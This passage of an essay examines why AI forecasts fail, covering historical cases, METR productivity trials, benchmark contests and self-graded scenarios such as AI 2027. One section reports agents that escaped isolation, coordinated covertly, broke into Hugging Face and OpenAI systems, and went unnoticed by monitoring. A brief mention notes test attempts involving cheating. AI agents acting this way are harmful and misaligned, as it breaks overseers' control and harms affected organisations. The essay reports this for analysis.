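The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected similar mistakes in his essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Guglielmo Marconi, who pioneered radio, expected people to use it mainly where they could not lay wires, such as between ships. He thought of it as a wireless telegraph, so his likely customers were shipping companies, newspapers and navies. Broadcasting to millions of listeners was a different business that needed cheap receivers and stations with something to broadcast.

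Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, were at first reluctant to apply for a patent on the laser because they saw no use for it in telephony. It had little use there until engineers combined it with optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries light over long distances. Rosenberg reports that the best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and that the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict optical fibre as well as understand the laser.

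Rosenberg also gives the example of the early computer. Its makers saw it as a machine for scientific calculation, and many people believed that a handful would meet the whole world's demand. This was reasonable when computers were huge, expensive and unreliable. Rosenberg argues that new technologies usually start out so primitive that their first form reveals little about their eventual uses. He chose striking cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often inventors are wrong. But the causes he describes are common. Inventors compare a new device with the one it replaces, and its most important uses may depend on things that other people have not yet invented.

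In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions have unintended effects. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* lists ignorance as the first cause and error as the second, especially the error of assuming that what happened last time will happen again. OpenAI's employees may have made this error if they based their bets on the modest audience for earlier models.

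Merton's next cause is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want one result so badly that they don't consider the others. A company racing to release a model before its competitor is one example. People may also act on a moral or religious principle without considering the consequences.

Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. In Merton's example, Karl Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped keep the forecast from coming true. Similarly, if Coxon's warning led governments to impose rules that averted a disaster, later readers might conclude that he had been wrong.

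In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people usually can't easily correct a technology after seeing its effects. If he is right, better foresight matters more. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, firms have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission in the early 1900s that considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem with cars. Surfacing the roads solved that problem. Traffic deaths, air pollution and suburbs that are unreachable without a car became obvious only after millions of people depended on driving.

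Collingridge's dilemma applies even to software that a company can update overnight, because an update changes only the product. It does not restore the skills that programmers have stopped practising, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Popper's limit on prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this ignorance was unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued as follows:

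1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim. If a forecaster could state today exactly what a physicist will discover in 2030, the discovery would already have been made, and the physicist could not make it in 2030. Popper also claimed that no predictor, including a calculating machine, can calculate its own future results before it reaches them. On his view, even a superhuman AI could not foresee its own discoveries.

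This rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but a measured quantity can be forecast without that knowledge. For decades, chip makers predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, without knowing the designs and materials that would make it possible. Similarly, someone in 2023 who had never heard of reasoning models could have extended METR's trend line to 2025 with only the past rate and a reason to expect it to continue.

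Popper accepted predictions of this kind. He wrote that his argument allowed for forecasts, such as those economists make, that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. But he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that sustain them. He pointed out that even population growth that has continued for thousands of years might change within a decade. Popper's argument therefore gives no reason to expect METR's trend either to continue or to change.

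Our inability to predict discoveries matters most when a single discovery would decide the outcome. For example, whether AI makes hacking more common by 2030 depends partly on defences that engineers have not yet invented. A forecaster might still predict the number of break-ins if attackers and defenders have improved at a steady pace relative to each other. But she can't know whether someone will break that trend by finding a cheap way to secure most software.

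Insiders learn about new methods before outsiders do, but they too lack knowledge of methods that nobody has found. OpenAI's researchers did not have to predict reasoning models in late 2023, because they had already built early versions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar limit in their own forecasts in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say they don't know what will follow the period they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

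### When a company's own systems surprise it

Developers can also fail to predict what their existing systems will do. In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They coordinated through message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* (2026). Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had never anticipated the way they coordinated, and noticed nothing until Hugging Face informed it.

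OpenAI tests its models for hacking ability, so it had reason to expect that they could break into computers. It did not foresee that they would use this ability outside the task, that the barriers between them would fail, or that its monitoring would miss all of it. A different score on a hacking test would not have shown whether any of these things would happen.

Pachocki says that during the incident the agents obeyed the limit on manipulating people but ignored others that OpenAI had tried to teach them in different settings. He attributes this to a problem of generalisation. Training covers a limited range of situations, and developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new ones. They rely heavily on reading the model's written reasoning to check its intentions, but Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable.

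The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says that later analyses traced such incidents mostly to flaws in engineering and oversight, which companies can reduce with established security practices. If so, the next break-in should be easier to prevent. But it would also mean that OpenAI overlooked ordinary weaknesses in a system it had built and was running itself, which gives little reason to trust the company's foresight.

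The same editorial opens with the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about the film business, "Nobody knows anything", and later recommends prudence over panic. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the remark, because if nobody knows what AI will do, people who call disaster implausible don't know either.

### Misjudging one's own work

People can misjudge how a technology affects their own work even when they use it every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were on mature projects that the programmers had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The table converts the results to a task that would take 100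 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What the developers forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| What they believed after it | 80 minutes |
| What METR measured | 119 minutes |

The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

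The mistake could persist through months of experience because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. If AI writes in two minutes what she would have typed in 20, she notices the 18 minutes saved but may not add up the time she spends explaining the task, waiting, and correcting the code.

In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) worried that readers might take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are generally useless. By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, also with a wide confidence interval. Those engineers were not working on projects they had known for years, where a person's own knowledge helps most.

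METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero change.

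METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half their tasks and for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

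Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take one hour each. AI cuts her total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures only the other seven and finds a saving of 10%.

The trial ran into a small version of Collingridge's dilemma. When METR could still find software developers willing to work without AI, the tools were too new for the results to show much about their later effect. A year later the tools were worth measuring, but the developers had come to depend on them.

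In its progress report for the same month, METR judged that recent AI was speeding developers up materially. So the 2025 participants may have been wrong about their own tools but roughly right about the next generation. Such beliefs are still weak evidence for a forecaster, because the developers felt faster in both years, whether or not their tools were speeding them up.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question, and made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR suspects they remembered the earlier gap between believed and measured productivity. If that is the reason, the estimates depend on what people have read about productivity as well as on how productive they are. The same caution applies to the informal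 polls in which Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain.

### Incentives and secrecy

Insiders may also have reasons to say things they don't believe. Alarm can help an AI company because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Alarm can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller accuses Anthropic's chief executive of trying to protect his business from competitors in this way.

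Optimism can be just as profitable. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, responded to OpenAI's latest model by saying "AGI has arrived" (AGI means AI at least as capable as people). Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, has raised $650 million. Its investors need to believe that the technology will work and that governments will permit it.

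Critics can find a selfish motive for almost any statement, so finding one does little to show whether the statement is true. It is more useful to ask how much more likely the developer would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability within a year. A company that profits from alarm would have an 80% chance of announcing the danger if it were real and a 60% chance if it were not. The announcement multiplies the reader's odds by 80/60, from 1:9 to 1.33:9, which raises the estimate only from 10% to about 13%.

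Suppose an employee would have a 0.5% chance of resigning to warn the public if the danger were real, and a 0.1% chance if it were not. Her resignation would multiply the odds that the danger is real by five and raise the estimate to 36%. She would give up a well-paid job by resigning, so she is unlikely to do it just to get attention. Warnings that go against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve some extra weight.

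Her resignation is much weaker evidence if the reader did not have her in mind beforehand. Among 1,000 such employees deciding independently, the chance that at least one resigns is 99% if the danger is real but still 63% if it isn't. News that somebody has resigned then raises the estimated chance of danger only to 15%. Several resignations would be stronger evidence, unless the employees had persuaded one another.

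Coxon says his warning is "not a marketing stunt". The Washington Times (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate how worried insiders are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The article also complains that hardly anyone has asked where such estimates come from.

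Sincere people can be mistaken, particularly outside their own field. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) summarises the AI researcher's view that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it will begin. Coxon's research on training is relevant to how fast models will improve, but not to how far an engineered disease would spread or how quickly health authorities would contain it.

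Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, thinks people should treat such estimates as "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes a paper in which he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible causes of human extinction. They concluded that an attacker would have to overcome major obstacles in each case, though they could not rule out extinction. These researchers know more than most AI developers about the obstacles, but they have not seen the unreleased models that might help someone overcome them. A good estimate requires knowledge of both the obstacles and the models, which few people have.

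In a leaked draft of the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns of "existential risks to humanity". The warning is very weak evidence of how likely the company thinks those risks are. It could frighten off buyers, but it also helps protect the company from lawsuits. American companies that sell shares have to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if they leave one out, so lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers.

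Secrecy makes all such statements harder to check. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets, since details of a training method could help competitors or criminals, but secrecy also lets them publish favourable evidence and hold back the rest. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. They had no control over what METR wrote, but as with METR's assessment of Anthropic, readers could not check all the evidence behind the report.

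## How earlier forecasts came out

Readers who cannot inspect a company's evidence can still check its forecasts once their dates have passed. Fair scoring requires an exact claim, a deadline and a judge with no stake in the result, and most famous forecasts about AI lack at least one of these. It also helps to separate forecasts about capability from those about social effects, and insiders' forecasts from outsiders', because the four kinds have tended to be wrong in different ways.

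### Contests about test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on the platform Hypermind in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. They competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school and university exams.

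*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the best scores on 30 June 2022. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Both scores were far above the range the forecasters had considered likely, and they had not expected the MATH score to pass 50% until 2025. AI also improved faster than they expected at understanding videos, but somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to cause errors.

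The MATH result came out on the date the forecasts were for. One day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, the choice of deadline can determine whether forecasts look too low or too high.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his forecast range, and the best MMLU score was slightly above the middle of his range. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. People can therefore forecast AI benchmarks, at least one year ahead and when they have just seen a large surprise.

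In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction). The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that later happened, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
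|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models raise all four scores at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

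The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across the 38 questions that have resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

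### More recent capability forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

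The finding rests on only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article, which means the experts had predicted about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, but together they had solved three. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how many more problems AI had become able to solve.

The panel was also cautious about time horizons. In April and May 2026, when the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts that model at 3.1 hours, and Naam's November essay puts it at about 4 hours.

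Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

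Cotra has revised her forecast, but neither the original nor the revision has been scored yet. Scoring them may be impossible, since both are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol fall below Cotra's original range if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and above it if METR excludes them.

Outsiders' forecasts have not always been too low. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran the survey in which Cotra came third. The respondents were mostly people early in AI careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

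| Benchmark | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

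### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a similar story in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that Kokotajlo had been right about nearly everything, except for details such as a predicted rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander also worked on *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

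A scenario is harder to score than a forecast because its writers add details they do not expect to come true exactly. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their AI 2027 scenario described (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four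 months later than they had predicted.

They published the underlying numbers and chose one of the less flattering options as their headline figure. They grouped their 15 predictions by subject before averaging them, because seven concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%. Grading a complicated forecast always involves such choices, and forecasters who grade themselves make them after seeing the result each choice gives.

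The project's original graph of time horizons mistakenly showed faster growth than its model predicted. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as a corrected run of the model predicted. The 104% figure is a fair test of the model, while 66% is the relevant score for readers who used the original graph to make plans.

Revising the estimate of the starting point can matter even more. By the project's own scoring, AI's contribution to research had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace, which a writer on the blog Second Thoughts considered the most important number in the exercise. Kokotajlo replied that most of the shortfall arose because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

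Suppose forecasters thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast and predicted that this would rise to 1.5 by the end of the year. They later estimate that it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. That gain of 0.25 is 83% of the 0.3 they predicted, so they were nearly right about the pace. But 1.25 is only 0.05 above their original starting estimate of 1.2, which is 17% of the predicted gain. The second percentage is so low mostly because they had overestimated the starting level.

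A reader of Second Thoughts raised the more basic objection that little in the scenario is extraordinary before early 2027, when AI suddenly takes over most office work. Someone could predict the ordinary part well and still be completely wrong about the rest. The grades for 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the later part, which made the scenario famous.

### Dates that moved in both directions

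Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, became less confident in its dates during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Slowing their scenario to 65% of its original pace would put the subsequent rise to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

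Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have mostly moved earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, the expected wait on Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to about five as of 2025, which put AGI at roughly 2030. But in July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus's question about the first general AI system was October 2032. The date had moved about two years later, although AI's test scores had risen quickly in the meantime.

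Revisions in both directions are a good sign. Forecasters who expect to bring their date forward again next year should bring it forward now, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests that they react too slowly to the evidence. The revisions do not show whether the date is right, and nobody can check that until AGI arrives or the date passes.

### Insiders on capability

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Jessica Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts. But Amodei said in October 2025 that it was already true inside Anthropic and at several companies that worked with it.

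Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast clearly failed. If he meant only Anthropic's, the outcome is still unclear. The company's essay *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, but that percentage may not measure the same thing as his.

The share of lines is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Suppose a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day while an AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI then writes 90% of the code without replacing any of her work. Taylor rejected the number of lines as a measure, and Demirer and colleagues' results support her, since 17 times as much code led to only 1.3 times as many releases.

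Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor judged the prediction mostly false, though she thought AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score.

OpenAI has done better, by its own account. In October 2025, it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded at only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI set and defined the target and also decided that it had been met, and an outside judge might have disagreed. Its next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

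### Radiologists, revenue and jobs

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, then part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His advice implied a forecast about jobs as well as capability. An American doctor starting specialist training that year would finish around 2021 and needed to know whether hospitals would still be hiring.

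The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, Derek Thompson observed that employment and wages in the profession were still rising. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten years he allowed for his forecast ended this month. AI can match radiologists on some kinds of scan, so his forecast of capability was partly right, but anyone who followed his advice gave up a good career.

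In 2025, the X commentator @kimmonismus predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs if developers had six more months to improve it. Taylor judged this false, and employment figures prove that it was.

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, still far too low because the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

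The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to attract much more attention.

### Whether forecasters underrate capability and overrate effects

Hanania contrasts AI's rapid progress with the absence of the expected disruption. Many people generalize from this that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change.

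The most direct test comes from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also overestimated economic indicators, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

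This fits the common summary, but Prieto himself gives reasons to doubt it. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that researchers rarely use for AI, and the number of papers may depend on when conferences take place. Most of the questions ended before ChatGPT appeared or soon after. The economic indicators included the market value of technology companies and their weight in the stock market, which reveal little about jobs or productivity.

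The evidence that forecasters underrate capability is much better, but it applies mainly to outsiders in organised contests. The Wharton team, also outsiders, forecast an early plateau, which proved too low. Amodei and Musk, both insiders, made forecasts that were too high. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 she collected were also too high, but warned that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

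Such selection can create a bias where none existed. Suppose 1,000 people forecast how many jobs AI will eliminate by 2027, and their forecasts turn out too low as often as too high. If newspapers report only the ten most dramatic forecasts, nearly all of those will be too high. Hinton's advice is famous because it was bold and visibly wrong, while hardly anyone remembers the people who expected radiology to carry on as before.

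Forecasting contests reduce this problem because they count everyone's answer, but their organisers still choose the questions. They often choose new benchmarks on which AI scores close to zero, so the result cannot fall much below the forecast but can rise far above it. Developers may then work hard to improve those scores.

Vague wording makes forecasts of AI's effects especially hard to score. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That could count as correct if one firm had a successful agent, or only if the whole economy changed. OpenAI also said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, a forecast so loosely worded that it is almost certain to come true.

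Some forecasts mix what AI can do with the effects it will have. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warned that AI capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident" would probably arrive in 2025. Taylor judged this likely false because she saw no strong indication of it. But a dangerous capability can exist for some time before anyone uses it to cause harm, so the absence of a disaster would not prove the forecast wrong.

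Hinton's defence, that he was wrong only about the timing, could excuse almost any failed forecast. A fair scorer should count a missed deadline as a miss, then check separately whether events have moved in the predicted direction. The share of code that AI writes has risen enormously since Amodei's forecast, so it is reasonable to call that forecast late. The number of radiologists has grown since Hinton's, so the claim that AI will reduce it later is a new forecast that needs its own deadline. Capability forecasts should also be scored separately on direction and timing. Forecasters correctly expected MATH scores to rise, but the scores passed 50% three years earlier than they had predicted.

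Revenue is the effect hardest to reconcile with the common summary, because forecasters have measured it best and they underestimated it. Revenue shows how much customers buy, not how much their own work improves, so it is reasonable to object to counting it as a social effect. But excluding it would leave almost no scored forecasts of social effects.

Only two of the forecasts here concern employment, and neither came with a probability. The AI Digest survey had 11 questions, and only those about revenue and public concern dealt with effects outside testing. FRI's 2022 tournament included a question about labour force participation, which resolves in 2030. FRI's expert panel predicts that people with up to a year of experience will still make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, and the first result is due at the end of this year. Sarma and colleagues conclude that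 too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whether forecasters' probabilities can be trusted.

Good short-term forecasters may not be better than others at long-term forecasting. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

The final table lists the main individual forecasts. Of the seven about effects, five were too high and two too low. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least five of seven would be too high 23% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that forecasters overestimate effects even if the cases had not been chosen for being famous.

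| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability, outsiders** | | | |
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | 50.3%, too low | Steinhardt |
| 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | 2021 | About 68%, too low | Steinhardt |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | Happened, probably too low | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 40.7%, about right | Epoch AI |
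| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5%, too high | AI Futures Project, the forecaster |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Late 2025 | At least 33%, too low | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 24-hour time horizon by end of 2026 | January 2026 | Not yet due; revised to over 100 hours | Cotra, the forecaster |
| **Capability, insiders** | | | |
| AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2024 | Mostly false, too high | Taylor |
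| AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | March 2025 | False, but disputed | Taylor; Amodei disagrees |
| Automated research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Declared met | OpenAI, the forecaster |
| **Effects, outsiders** | | | |
| Rise in AI propaganda by 2026 | 2021 | Did not appear, too high | Alexander, a later collaborator |
| $16 billion combined revenue by end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | $30.4 billion, too low | Epoch AI |
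| 2% of Americans naming technology as the top problem in 2025 | Around January 2025 | About 0.6%, too high | Epoch AI |
| $18 billion revenue for the leading company in 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion, slightly too low | AI Futures Project, the forecaster |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | April 2025 | Reached in October, too high | AI Futures Project, the forecaster |
| Half of white-collar jobs replaced after six more months | 2025 | False, too high | Taylor |
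| **Effects, insiders** | | | |
| No need to train more radiologists | November 2016 | Employment grew, too high | No formal judge |

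## How to forecast and decide when the insiders are unsure too

When an insider admits that she does not know what AI will do to society, her admission is evidence of how much she knows. It is also evidence about AI only if she would be more likely to make it in some possible futures than in others. The same is true of developers' warnings.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will have very large social effects by 2035. If insiders would admit their ignorance 90% of the time whether or not such effects were coming, their admission leaves his estimate at 20%. If they would admit it 90% of the time before large effects and 80% of the time otherwise, his odds rise from 1:4 to 1.125:4, which is 22%. The developers' uncertainty therefore doesn't show that the fuss is hype or that disaster is near, though some people draw each conclusion from it.

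When insiders admit that they are unsure, a forecaster should become less confident in any narrow forecast. Suppose he had relied on their guesses and given an 80% chance to progress close to the trend, 10% to much slower progress and 10% to much faster progress. If he learns that the insiders had little basis for those guesses, he might change these figures to 50%, 25% and 25%. Much slower and much faster progress would then both seem more likely to him than before, by the same amount.

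Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds every year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, fivefold growth by about 10 million, and twentyfold growth by about 10 trillion. The average of these three results is about 340 times the middle one, because the highest is so much larger than the others. They warn that the margins of uncertainty "rapidly explode" and that a mean or median may therefore be of little use to someone making a decision.

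The same researchers do not know what the best AI system of 2032 will be able to do, but they have good reason to think that today's abilities will be much cheaper by then. They calculate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload should fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment in computing grows more slowly. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

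### Weighing experts who disagree

Ten experts who agree provide much less evidence if they all formed their views from the same chart. Costa measured this kind of dependence in his collection of AI results by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares, which gave 0.542. One divided by 0.542 is 1.85, so the results came from 16 sources but were as concentrated as if fewer than two had supplied equal shares.

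A similar calculation works for people. If n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

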